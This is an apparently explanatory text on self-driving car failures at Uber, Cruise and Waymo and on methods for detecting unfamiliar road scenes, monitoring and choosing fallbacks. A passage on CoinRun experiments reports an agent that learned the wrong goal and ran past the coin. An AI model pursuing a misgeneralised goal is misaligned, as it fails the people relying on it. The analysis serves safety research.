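A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the lost tracking history mattered more than the suppressed braking. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph because the braking force could not build up quickly enough. At 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 50 metres away, and the car could have stopped within the same limits in about 42 metres. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the crash without triggering the emergency rule.

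Uber relied on the operator to cover such failures. She looked down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

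Uber revised its software to address several of the failures that led to the crash. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the severity of the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

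### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove about another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The reports that Cruise (2024) released include a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions about the car's design.

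The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next one, in front of the Nissan.

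The first failure was in prediction. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's route, but not whether the two would conflict with each other. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. By then the software was recognising her only intermittently. It sent its first braking command about half a second later, because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead. The software did not need to identify her correctly to brake, but the car had already covered about two-thirds of the distance, and it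 hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car then needed more than a second to stop. It added that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when the car could have braked in time. Koopman argues that the car had time to stop, and that a pedestrian stranded in traffic was already a warning sign. He seems to be right about the time, but it is less clear whether software could act on such a warning without also braking for many pedestrians who are in no danger.

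The software then misidentified the type of collision. It worked out the location of the impact from its latest tracking data, but the lidar sensors it used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, because the car blocked their view of the rest of her. It classified the collision as a side impact, although she had gone under the front of the car. The response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

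The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the car's position as a stopping place. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected when it was already moving. Cruise acknowledged that the sequence of events caused serious injury.

According to Exponent, the intermittent labels did not cause this second movement, because the collision software treated anything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. Cruise's response therefore did not depend on the label, which might have helped in Tempe, but it still depended on an accurate position.

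The manoeuvre that dragged her was itself a fallback, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman stresses that this condition, despite its name, does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Under Chow's rule, if blocking the lane for a minute does 1 unit of harm and driving off with a person underneath does 10,000, the car should move only if it is at least 99.99% certain that nobody is there.

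The Cruise car eventually stopped because of a fault monitor. The trapped woman made a wheel slip, the difference in wheel speeds put the system into a degraded state, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise had designed the monitor to detect malfunctions, not people. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and Uber's system had likewise reported no failures in Tempe, so a check that every component was working would have missed both errors.

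### Waymo's recall over flooded roads

The Waymo car that water swept into a San Antonio creek in April 2026 made its error at a later stage. It recognised the water but chose the wrong action, slowing down without stopping. Waymo told NHTSA that the defect affected driving on faster roads, and estimated that it was present in all 3,791 recalled vehicles, which ran the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system.

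Waymo left the cause field on the recall form blank, so it is uncertain why the car kept going. The software may have judged that the water was probably shallow, or given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a 40 mph road. The second explanation would fit a defect that appears on faster roads, but the filing does not confirm it.

Slowing down often made sense in the earlier example of an unknown object on the road because it made an impact less severe, but deep water can carry away a slow car too. That example assigned penalties of 5 for slowing and 20 for stopping on an empty road. Assume the same penalties here, with a penalty of 1,000 for entering deep water at any speed, and a car that estimates a 95% chance that the water is shallow. Continuing then has an expected penalty of 50, slowing without stopping has one of 5 + 50 = 55, and stopping has one of 20, so slowing is the worst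 of the three. In practice, slowing has some value because it gives the sensors more time to judge the depth, but only if the car can still stop afterwards.

Stopping can also cause problems, as it did in November when Waymo's stuck cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco. A rule that stops the car at any sign of water would prevent a repeat of the San Antonio incident, but in a storm the stopped cars could block many roads at once. To do better, a car has to estimate the water's depth or receive warnings early enough to choose another route.

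### Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones

Waymo's other recall, of 3,871 vehicles, involved errors in more than one link. The first six events were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into a freeway construction zone. These zones were planned in advance, so the car could have received information about them from a second source even if it misread the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

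On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off lanes with active construction. Waymo gave NHTSA two explanations that could both apply here: the cars didn't recognise the zone, or they gave too much priority to other hazards. If the second applies, the cars chose the wrong action, as with the flood. A planner that compares dangers can steer into a closed lane if it underestimates the danger there, even if it has recognised every cone.

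The filings do not identify the other hazards or specify how many of the seven cars made each error. They mention no collisions or injuries, though driving at speed through a construction zone puts workers and passengers at risk.

In the first version of the recall report, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. The July version describes software that recognizes construction zones better and gives them higher priority relative to other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which is useful because it doesn't have to be certain. Slowing down makes more sense here than in a flood, since it shortens the stopping distance and makes any impact less severe. Waymo also improved its information about planned zones and expanded what remote staff can do if a car enters one. It began updating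 the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June.

### Whether novelty explains these failures

Novelty, a common explanation for such failures, does not account for all of them, so more varied training data and a better alarm for unfamiliar scenes would not be a complete remedy. The Cruise crash fits the explanation best, because few cars ever have a pedestrian thrown in front of them by another vehicle. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her. But the most damaging decision was to drive off after a collision without knowing where she was, and the same uncertainty can follow many ordinary collisions. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

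The Tempe crash fits less well. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. Uber also trained its operators to deal with them. A person with a bicycle may be hard to classify without being new, like the ambiguous image in the softmax example. NTSB did not report how often such people appeared in the training data, so rarity may have contributed to the unstable labels. But rarity does not explain why the software ignored the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her label changed, which was a design decision.

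Novelty explains the flood case least. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes would have added little to the warning the car already had. The public record can't rule out that flooded fast roads were rare in Waymo's development, which would have made the correct response unfamiliar even though the water was not. A Waymo car made a similar error in September 2025. It slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

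These cases show that novelty is not the only cause of failure. We can't tell from them how often each kind of failure happens, because they include only failures that led to an investigation or a recall.

| Case | Where the chain broke | The system's estimate of the scene | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Recognition and prediction; the braking rule and the operator then failed to prevent the crash | A vehicle, bicycle or unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Pedestrian killed |
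| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Prediction before the impact; recognition and fallback after it | A side collision, with the car not yet in an acceptable stopping place | Pedestrian seriously injured |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Choice of action | Water that might be too deep to cross | Empty car swept into a creek; nobody injured |
| Waymo, construction zones, Phoenix, 2026 | Recognition | No closure recognised | No collision or injury mentioned in the recall reports |
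| Waymo, construction zones, Bay Area, 2026 | Recognition, choice of action, or both | No construction zone, or one that mattered less than another hazard | No collision or injury mentioned in the recall reports |

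## Detecting unfamiliar scenes from a moving car

A car that cannot recognise a closed ramp might still detect that the scene is unusual and slow down. Detection methods for cars resemble those for chatbots, but a car has much less time. A chatbot can generate ten answers and compare them, while a car whose camera records ten frames a second has a tenth of a second to process each one. Most detectors therefore compute a novelty score for each frame or each part of it, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

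### Five novelty scores

The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability, 1 − max p_i. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and *VOLTA* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used baseline. It works only if the network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and often the network isn't, as with the horse that got the same probabilities as a cyclist.

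Energy, which Liu and colleagues proposed as a novelty score in 2020, uses the raw scores s_i from before the softmax step:

E = −ln Σ exp(s_i).

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, while energy also depends on how high the scores are. The table shows both measures for the four images from the softmax example.

| Image | 1 − highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
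| Cyclist in daylight | 0.16 | −4.2 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0.51 | −3.7 |
| Horse from the side | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| Horse from behind | 0.67 | 1.9 |

An energy threshold of 0 separates the horses from the people, which no threshold on the highest probability can do. The logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest raw score. That sum is −0.17 for both the cyclist (−4.17 + 4) and the horse from the side (1.83 − 2), so they have the same highest probability even though their energies differ. However, these raw scores are invented. Nothing in training forces a real network to give low raw scores to horses, because it has never trained on them.

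A third approach measures how far an input is from the training examples. It uses the network's features, the activations in one of its later layers, because distances between raw images mean little. If f(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix (which records how much the features vary, separately and together), the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

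d(x) = min over c of √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)].

When features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance divides an object's difference from the class average on each feature by that feature's standard deviation. If an object differs from the average cyclist by 3 units on one feature, its distance on that feature is 3 when the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.75 when it is 4. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the measure in 1936, and Lee and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018. Another version uses the distance to the nearest training examples, so it does not assume that each class forms a single cluster. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that feature-based methods need a lot of computation.

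Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised such ensembles as a measure of uncertainty in 2017. If H is the entropy of a set of probabilities, one measure of disagreement is

D = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

Suppose three networks classify an image of a horse, and each assigns 100% to a different class. Their average prediction is one third for each class, which has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the difference, D, is 1.10. If all three networks instead see a person pushing a bicycle and assign 50% each to "cyclist" and "pedestrian", both entropies are 0.69 and D = 0. Disagreement between networks can therefore distinguish a lack of knowledge from real ambiguity. But three networks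 need three times the computation of one, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

Finally, a car can compare its sensors. Suppose a grey mattress lies on a grey road. The camera software gives a 5% probability that an obstacle is there, while the lidar software, which has measured points 20 cm above the surface, gives 90%. The car can treat this difference of 85 percentage points as a warning without needing a list of possible objects. Heavy rain or a misaligned sensor can cause the same conflict, so the warning may be false.

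### How the scores perform on road scenes

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for a perfect one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

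*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) measured both of these on real roads, at night and in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. The test scenes contained objects missing from the training labels, such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts. Some were there by chance, and the researchers had placed others on or beside the road. The networks label each lidar point separately, so the rates below are shares of points.

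| Network and score | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| LIDO, feature-based score | 91.7% | 32.7% |
| LCPS-lidar, highest class probability | 78.8% | 47.3% |
| LCPS-lidar, energy | 46.9% | 82.6% |
| Mask4Former3D, highest class probability | 79.4% | 98.7% |
| Mask4Former3D, energy | 70.8% | 98.2% |
| P3Former, highest class probability | 26.4% | 99.5% |
| P3Former, energy | 37.9% | 99.8% |

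The same score did well on one network and very badly on another. On P3Former, the highest class probability was worse than guessing because it was usually higher for unfamiliar points than for familiar ones. Energy had the advantage in the horse example, but it did worse than the highest class probability on four of the five networks tested with both scores, including two that also used a camera.

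AUROC also hides failures that matter on the road. Using the highest class probability, LCPS-lidar and Mask4Former3D have almost the same AUROC, but Mask4Former3D has twice the false-alarm rate. It ranks most unfamiliar points correctly but gives more than 5% of them some of the lowest novelty scores, so catching 95% of unfamiliar points requires flagging nearly every point in the scene.

Even LIDO, the best detector, would be hard to use. Yan and colleagues set a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar points in a separate set of scenes, then applied it to the test scenes. Of the test points that were flagged, unfamiliar or both, 1.07% were both. This implies that about 99 of every 100 points LIDO flagged were ordinary.

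The test shows what happens when a network combines sensors, though it does not directly measure conflict between them. Adding a camera to LCPS raised the AUROC of energy from 46.9% to 74.9%, while adding one to Mask4Former3D lowered it from 70.8% to 47.3%. A network that learns to merge data from its sensors into one label may lose information about where they disagree. The camera versions used only a front view, while the lidar covered all directions, so the comparison is weak evidence about cars with cameras all round.

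The ranking is different again for ordinary photographs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 84.0% for energy over five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 82.6% for nearest neighbours, 81.6% for the highest class probability and 66.7% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance scored 89.8% on images of textures but 48.5% on the hardest set, slightly worse than guessing.

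Detectors designed for camera images of roads do much better. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its detector with earlier ones on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark with two tracks. The Anomaly Track concentrates on things like animals and unusual vehicles, and the Obstacle Track on small objects such as boxes and debris, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). On the Anomaly Track, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 40.8% for a 2022 detector, 2.0% for UNO (2024) and 2.5% for LARAD. On the Obstacle Track, several detectors are below 0.1%.

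Some of the improvement probably comes from training on artificial anomalies, which the detectors in DriveOSS did not have. A common method is to paste objects from other photographs into street scenes. This should work best when real anomalies resemble the pasted objects. No detector in Mu and colleagues' comparison is best at everything. On a benchmark of lost objects on roads, PixOOD has a false-alarm rate of 0.54%, compared with LARAD's 11.58%, but PixOOD's rate on the Anomaly Track is 54.33%.

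These rates are also shares of pixels, and 0.07% of a 1920 × 1080 image is about 1,450 pixels. The rate does not show whether those pixels form one false object or a hundred.

### Why a good score may be useless on the road

Suppose a detector judges whole frames, catches 95% of unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%. The car records 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1 frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar. In an average hour, the detector produces

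- 36,000 × 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.34 true alarms
- 36,000 × 0.99999 × 0.05 ≈ 1,800 false alarms.

Only about 1 alarm in 5,300 is real. A car that braked at every alarm would brake every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.001% while the detection rate stayed at 95%.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one unfamiliar input with one familiar input, regardless of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. It would be 99% whether they made up half of all frames or one in a billion. Fixing the detection rate at 95% also leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled, while a developer may need to set the false-alarm rate to what the car can tolerate and then measure detection. *SAFe* (2026) also reports the share of unfamiliar pixels caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is closer to what a developer needs, although 5% is still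 far too high for a moving car.

### Combining frames

A real object on the road normally stays in view for more than one frame. Suppose each unfamiliar object is visible for three seconds, or 30 frames. At 0.36 unfamiliar frames an hour, the car meets one such object about every 83 hours. Suppose also that the detector raises an alarm only after flagging five frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance that it flags all five frames in a given run of ordinary ones is 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, which means one false alarm in about 89 hours. The detector would still catch nearly every unfamiliar object, so roughly half of its alarms would be real. Waiting from the first frame to the fifth delays the alarm by 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 7 metres.

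In practice, errors are correlated from frame to frame. If an odd shadow or a picture on the back of a bus causes a false alarm, it will probably do so for as long as it is in view. If the 1,800 false flags come in runs of 20, there are 90 false alarms an hour, and waiting for five frames removes none of them. The actual benefit of waiting lies between this case and full independence, and a developer can only measure it by recording long drives. Missed detections persist too, since a mattress that looks like road in one frame will probably look like road in the next. Sinha and colleagues point out that the inputs on a trip are correlated over time, while standard methods assume they are independent. DriveOSS tests only single frames, so its results do not show how much combining frames would help.

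A sequence of frames can also reveal errors that no single frame shows. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor by Chen and colleagues that looks for labels that change back and forth and objects that suddenly disappear. Such a monitor might have detected the changing labels in the Tempe crash without determining whether the pedestrian was unfamiliar.

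### Filtering by the planned path

The car can ignore most unfamiliar objects near a road, such as a sculpture in a garden. If only one in twenty of the 90 false alarms an hour involves something the car could reach, ignoring the rest leaves between four and five an hour. Yan and colleagues filter their labels similarly. They count an object as an anomaly only if it is on the drivable surface or right beside it, and leave out permanent objects further away, such as bus shelters.

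The filter has to allow for movement. In Tempe, a filter that relied on the Uber software's mistaken predictions would have discarded alarms about the pedestrian until it was too late. A safer filter would keep alarms about any object that could reach the car's path in time to be hit, even if the object is predicted to go elsewhere. It would also keep more false alarms, especially on streets with many people on the pavement.

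Predicting the car's mistakes may be even better. Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors that check the operational design domain, monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and monitors that detect when a particular model is likely to be wrong. They cite work by Guerin and colleagues showing that novelty is at best a rough guide to a model's errors. In DriveOSS, for example, LIDO's average accuracy score on objects it had learned to recognise, which measures overlap with the correct labels, fell from 58.4% in the ordinary validation scenes to 41.0% in the test scenes. An alarm that detected only unfamiliar objects, such as ladders and shopping carts, would miss these errors on familiar ones.

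### The theoretical limit

No detector can work for every possible kind of novelty. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study a detector that learns only from familiar examples and must then separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If the same input can come from either group, some errors are unavoidable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the task can be impossible even if the two groups never overlap and there is no limit on the number of training examples.

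This is because a finite set of examples is compatible with too many possibilities. Suppose a detector has learned from objects 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres tall, and then encounters one of 1.15 metres. All heights between 1.0 and 1.2 may be familiar, with 1.15 missing from the sample by chance. Or the familiar objects may come only in certain exact heights, and everything between them is new. The training examples are the same in both cases, so no detector can be right in both. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves related results, including necessary conditions for a detector to learn to achieve the best possible AUROC.

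Assumptions about the world can make the task possible. The easiest one to apply is that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. Under this assumption, a detector that accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags the rest never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples. This detector is the nearest-neighbour score with a threshold of τ, which helps explain why distance in feature space can work.

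Garov and Chaudhuri show that a developer can fix a sufficient number of examples in advance if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, but that number can be enormous. If inputs have a single feature, spread evenly over a range 10τ wide, a few well-placed examples cover it. With ten features that each have this range, covering half of the space takes about two billion examples, and networks use far more than ten features. Real data are not spread evenly, which is probably one reason detectors work.

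It also helps to assume that the probability density of the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly, which rules out cases like the exact heights. Assuming that the familiar inputs form a region without holes or dents works if their distribution also has a density, but is not enough on its own. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these, but a developer cannot confirm that the next unfamiliar scene on the road will have them too.

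### Familiar objects in the wrong place

The assumption that unfamiliar scenes differ from the training data can fail for a detector that looks at objects one by one, because a traffic cone in the middle of a lane looks the same as the cones it was trained on. Mu and colleagues argue that existing detectors look for unusual textures and miss objects that are unusual only in their position. To train LARAD, they moved ordinary background objects in street images onto the road, making more than 6,000 images in which only the layout was strange. They attribute LARAD's weaker results on lost objects to its reliance on layout, since many of those objects are very small and isolated.

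Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how hard this kind of change can be to detect. An agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin, which is always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, still avoiding enemies and gaps. It has learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let such an agent ask for help from another agent trained with the coin in random places. It tested five measures based on the probabilities or raw scores of the agent's actions, and an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, applied to both the game images and the agent's features. Over 1,000 levels, none of these methods beat asking at random moments. The measures based on actions mostly triggered a request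 once the agent had reached the wall, and rarely when it passed the coin.

The agent's features seemed to contain no information about the coin. The researchers trained two more systems on the changed levels to decide when to ask. The one given the images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and had apparently learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent could succeed during training without recognising the coin, so it did not need to represent it. A car's network could similarly lack any feature for an object that never affected its training, and a distance computed from its features would then not reveal the object.

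Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a later version of the experiment in which the helper kept control for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other, it asked with the same fixed probability at every step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than randomly deciding at the start of a level whether to ask.

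A fixed probability works because time spent in a level is a clue. If the agent asks for help with a probability of 1% at each step, it has an 18% chance of asking within 20 steps and an 87% chance within 200, so it mostly asks in levels where it has been running for a long time without finding the coin. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall is harmless. A car driving towards deep water could be in the water before its trip became unusually long. Plaut also calls all the methods moderately successful at best. The result supports comparing any elaborate detector with a very simple one, but it doesn't support using the simple one in a car.

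### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so it can interpret a scene using knowledge missing from the car's own training data. For example, if a lorry is carrying traffic lights, a detector trained on street images may recognise each light correctly without flagging anything unusual. A vision-language model may be able to describe the lights as cargo, so the car can disregard them.

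Language has a smaller measured advantage in finding unfamiliar objects. *LARAD* describes another detector that compares image features with text prompts, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds language information to an existing detector. On the RoadAnomaly benchmark, this lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% detection only from 13.2% to 12.9%. LARAD, which has no language component, reports 4.0% on that benchmark. Adding language helped more on another benchmark, mainly by reducing false alarms in normal background. Mu and colleagues add that vision-language models do not explicitly represent spatial relations, so they struggle to judge whether an object belongs where it is. If so, they could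 identify the cone in the lane but fail to flag it as out of place.

Delay is another obstacle. In DriveOSS, computing a score such as energy from a network's existing output took at most 0.25 milliseconds. The networks took between about 51 and 180 milliseconds a frame on a powerful graphics card, and the slowest would already fall behind a camera that records ten frames a second. A model that writes a description generates it word by word. If that takes one second, a car at 40 mph travels about 18 metres in that time. In the Cruise crash, the last chance to avoid contact came 0.78 seconds before the impact, so a monitor this slow would not have helped. It might still help with a flood or a closed ramp that is visible from far away.

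A car can use a slow vision-language model by running a fast detector on every frame and sending the model only the flagged scenes. With the numbers above, the model would examine 90 scenes an hour instead of 36,000 frames. It can't recover anything the detector missed, and it might classify a real hazard as harmless, so the car would need to start slowing down before the answer arrived.

Some developers go further and have the model drive. In 2024, Waymo described EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images into a planned path written as text. Waymo acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few frames at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computation. General knowledge may help such a model in situations missing from its driving data. But if one model both interprets the scene and chooses the path, misreading the scene also affects the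 path, and there may be no separate output to check it against.

These models can also hallucinate. Rohrbach and colleagues showed in 2018 that image-captioning systems sometimes mention objects that are not in the image, often ones that would be plausible in such a scene. An invented pedestrian could make a car brake unnecessarily, and an invented gap in a line of cones could lead it into a construction zone. Language models explained invented terms more readily when a question assumed that the terms existed, so "What is the obstacle ahead?" may be a riskier prompt than "Is there an obstacle ahead?" A car can usually use lidar to check whether an object is standing where the model places it, but not to check that the traffic lights on a lorry are cargo.

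## Choosing what the car does when it cannot continue safely

About half of the alarms from the detector in the last section were false, even under favourable assumptions. An emergency stop at every alarm would create new dangers, so the car needs several fallbacks of different strengths. It can then respond to a doubtful alarm with a small change, and stop only when nothing milder is safe.

### From wider margins to a stop in the lane

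| Fallback | What the car must still see and do | When the fallback is itself dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | Locate the object and the lane edges, and steer precisely | Moving away from one hazard brings the car close to another, such as oncoming traffic |
| Lower speed | See the road ahead, track the traffic behind and brake gently | Faster traffic is close behind, or the slower car still enters the hazard |
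| Another route | Know its position, have a correct map and drive normally as far as the turning | The hazard comes before the turning, or the new route has hazards of its own |
| Pulling over | See beside and behind it, cross any lanes in between and recognise a clear space | Sensors on that side have failed, or a person may be beside or under the car |
| Stopping in lane | Stay in its lane and brake, with enough clear road ahead | Traffic behind is fast or cannot see the car, or the car stops on a level crossing or in the way of an ambulance |

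The fallbacks are ordered from mildest to strongest, but a stronger one doesn't always demand more of the car. Pulling over relies more on the sensors than stopping in the lane does, so a car whose sensors no longer cover one side may have to stop where it is.

A car has little room to widen its margins, since one that is 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane can move only 0.85 m to either side before it leaves the lane. Changing route usually requires information from beyond sensor range, because a car doing 30 mph reaches something 80 m away in six seconds.

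Slowing down is often the best first response. In his interview with Creighton, Dietterich said that, generally speaking, "removing energy from the system is a good idea". Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 65 to 45 mph removes about half of it. But a lorry behind the car that is still doing 65 mph then closes on it at 20 mph.

Stopping in its lane removes the car's own kinetic energy, but other vehicles can still hit it at speed. Suppose it stops on a 65 mph road just beyond a bend, where drivers behind first see it from 120 m away. A driver travelling at 65 mph who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s² will hit it at about 43 mph.

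### The distance a car needs to stop

A car at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 65 mph (29 m/s), with one second to react and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 29 + 84 = 113 m to stop. If it recognises a hazard 80 m ahead, it travels 29 m before the brakes act and has 51 m left. It hits the hazard at about 41 mph. Waiting for five camera frames to confirm an alarm, as in the last section, would add 0.4 seconds and 12 m.

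Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within a distance d:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad).

The table uses a reaction time of one second throughout. The braking rates are only illustrative, since grip varies with tyres and surface.

| Braking rate | Distance needed from 65 mph | Highest speed for stopping within 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (hard, dry road) | 89 m | 61 mph |
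| 5 m/s² (firm) | 113 m | 53 mph |
| 2 m/s² (packed snow) | 239 m | 36 mph |

Even hard braking on a dry road cannot stop the car in time if it recognises the hazard only 80 m ahead. A car that can recognise hazards only at that distance, for example because of fog, has to slow down before a hazard is visible. An object counts as recognised only when the software treats it as a reason to stop, which in Tempe happened long after the radar had detected the pedestrian.

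Steering can take less distance than stopping. To move 2 m sideways with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the car needs about 1.6 seconds, or 47 m at 65 mph. The one-second reaction time brings the total to 76 m, just under the 80 m available. But the car would leave its lane by more than a metre, so this works only if it has already detected that the space beside it is clear.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

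If the car waits for an alarm before it plans a stop, there may be no safe way left to stop. Simple software can prevent this by ensuring that the car always has a safe stop available.

1. The car stores a plan that brings it to rest in a place it has checked.
2. Its planner proposes the next short move, perhaps a tenth of a second of driving.
3. Before making the move, the software looks for a new stopping plan that begins where the move would end.
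4. If it finds one, the car makes the move and stores the new plan. If it doesn't, the car starts the plan it already has.

The car still has a way to stop after either choice, because the unfinished part of a stopping plan is itself a stopping plan. The same is true after every later move, so a car that starts the trip with a safe stop always has one. The car needs to know only that the space it would stop in is clear, not what an obstacle is.

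The argument depends on the brakes working as expected and the space staying clear. Other people can enter that space, as happened to the Cruise car. At 30 mph the car needs about 31 m to stop, and if its software assumed that anyone on the pavement might step out, the car would crawl along most city streets. Designers therefore assume limits on how other people will move, and the guarantee holds only while people stay within them.

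The rule also depends on what counts as a safe place. In a long tunnel without a hard shoulder, the car can only stop in the lane. If the designer considers that unacceptable, the car must decide whether to enter before it reaches the tunnel. On a flooded road, stopping in the water doesn't count as safe, so the car should stop at the edge unless it has established that the water is shallow. In 2018, Dietterich's team planned a similar search that looks ahead through the likely results of each action and raises an alarm if they lead to an unfamiliar state.

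### Monitoring the operational design domain

Some dangers develop slowly enough for the car to act before it sees a specific hazard. *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes how engineers monitor the car's surroundings for anything outside its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. These conditions fall into three groups: the environment (such as weather and light), the scenery (such as junctions and types of road) and moving things such as traffic. When a Level 3 car leaves its domain, a driver can take over, but a Level 4 car has to stop by itself.

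It is better for a car to react before conditions reach its limit. Suppose a car is not allowed to drive in heavy rain, and the exits on its freeway are 3 km apart. At 25 m/s, it can take two minutes to reach the next exit. If the car reacts only once the rain is heavy, it must either drive outside its domain for up to two minutes or stop on the shoulder. It can avoid both by using a forecast, or by slowing down and taking an early exit when the rain reaches a lower limit.

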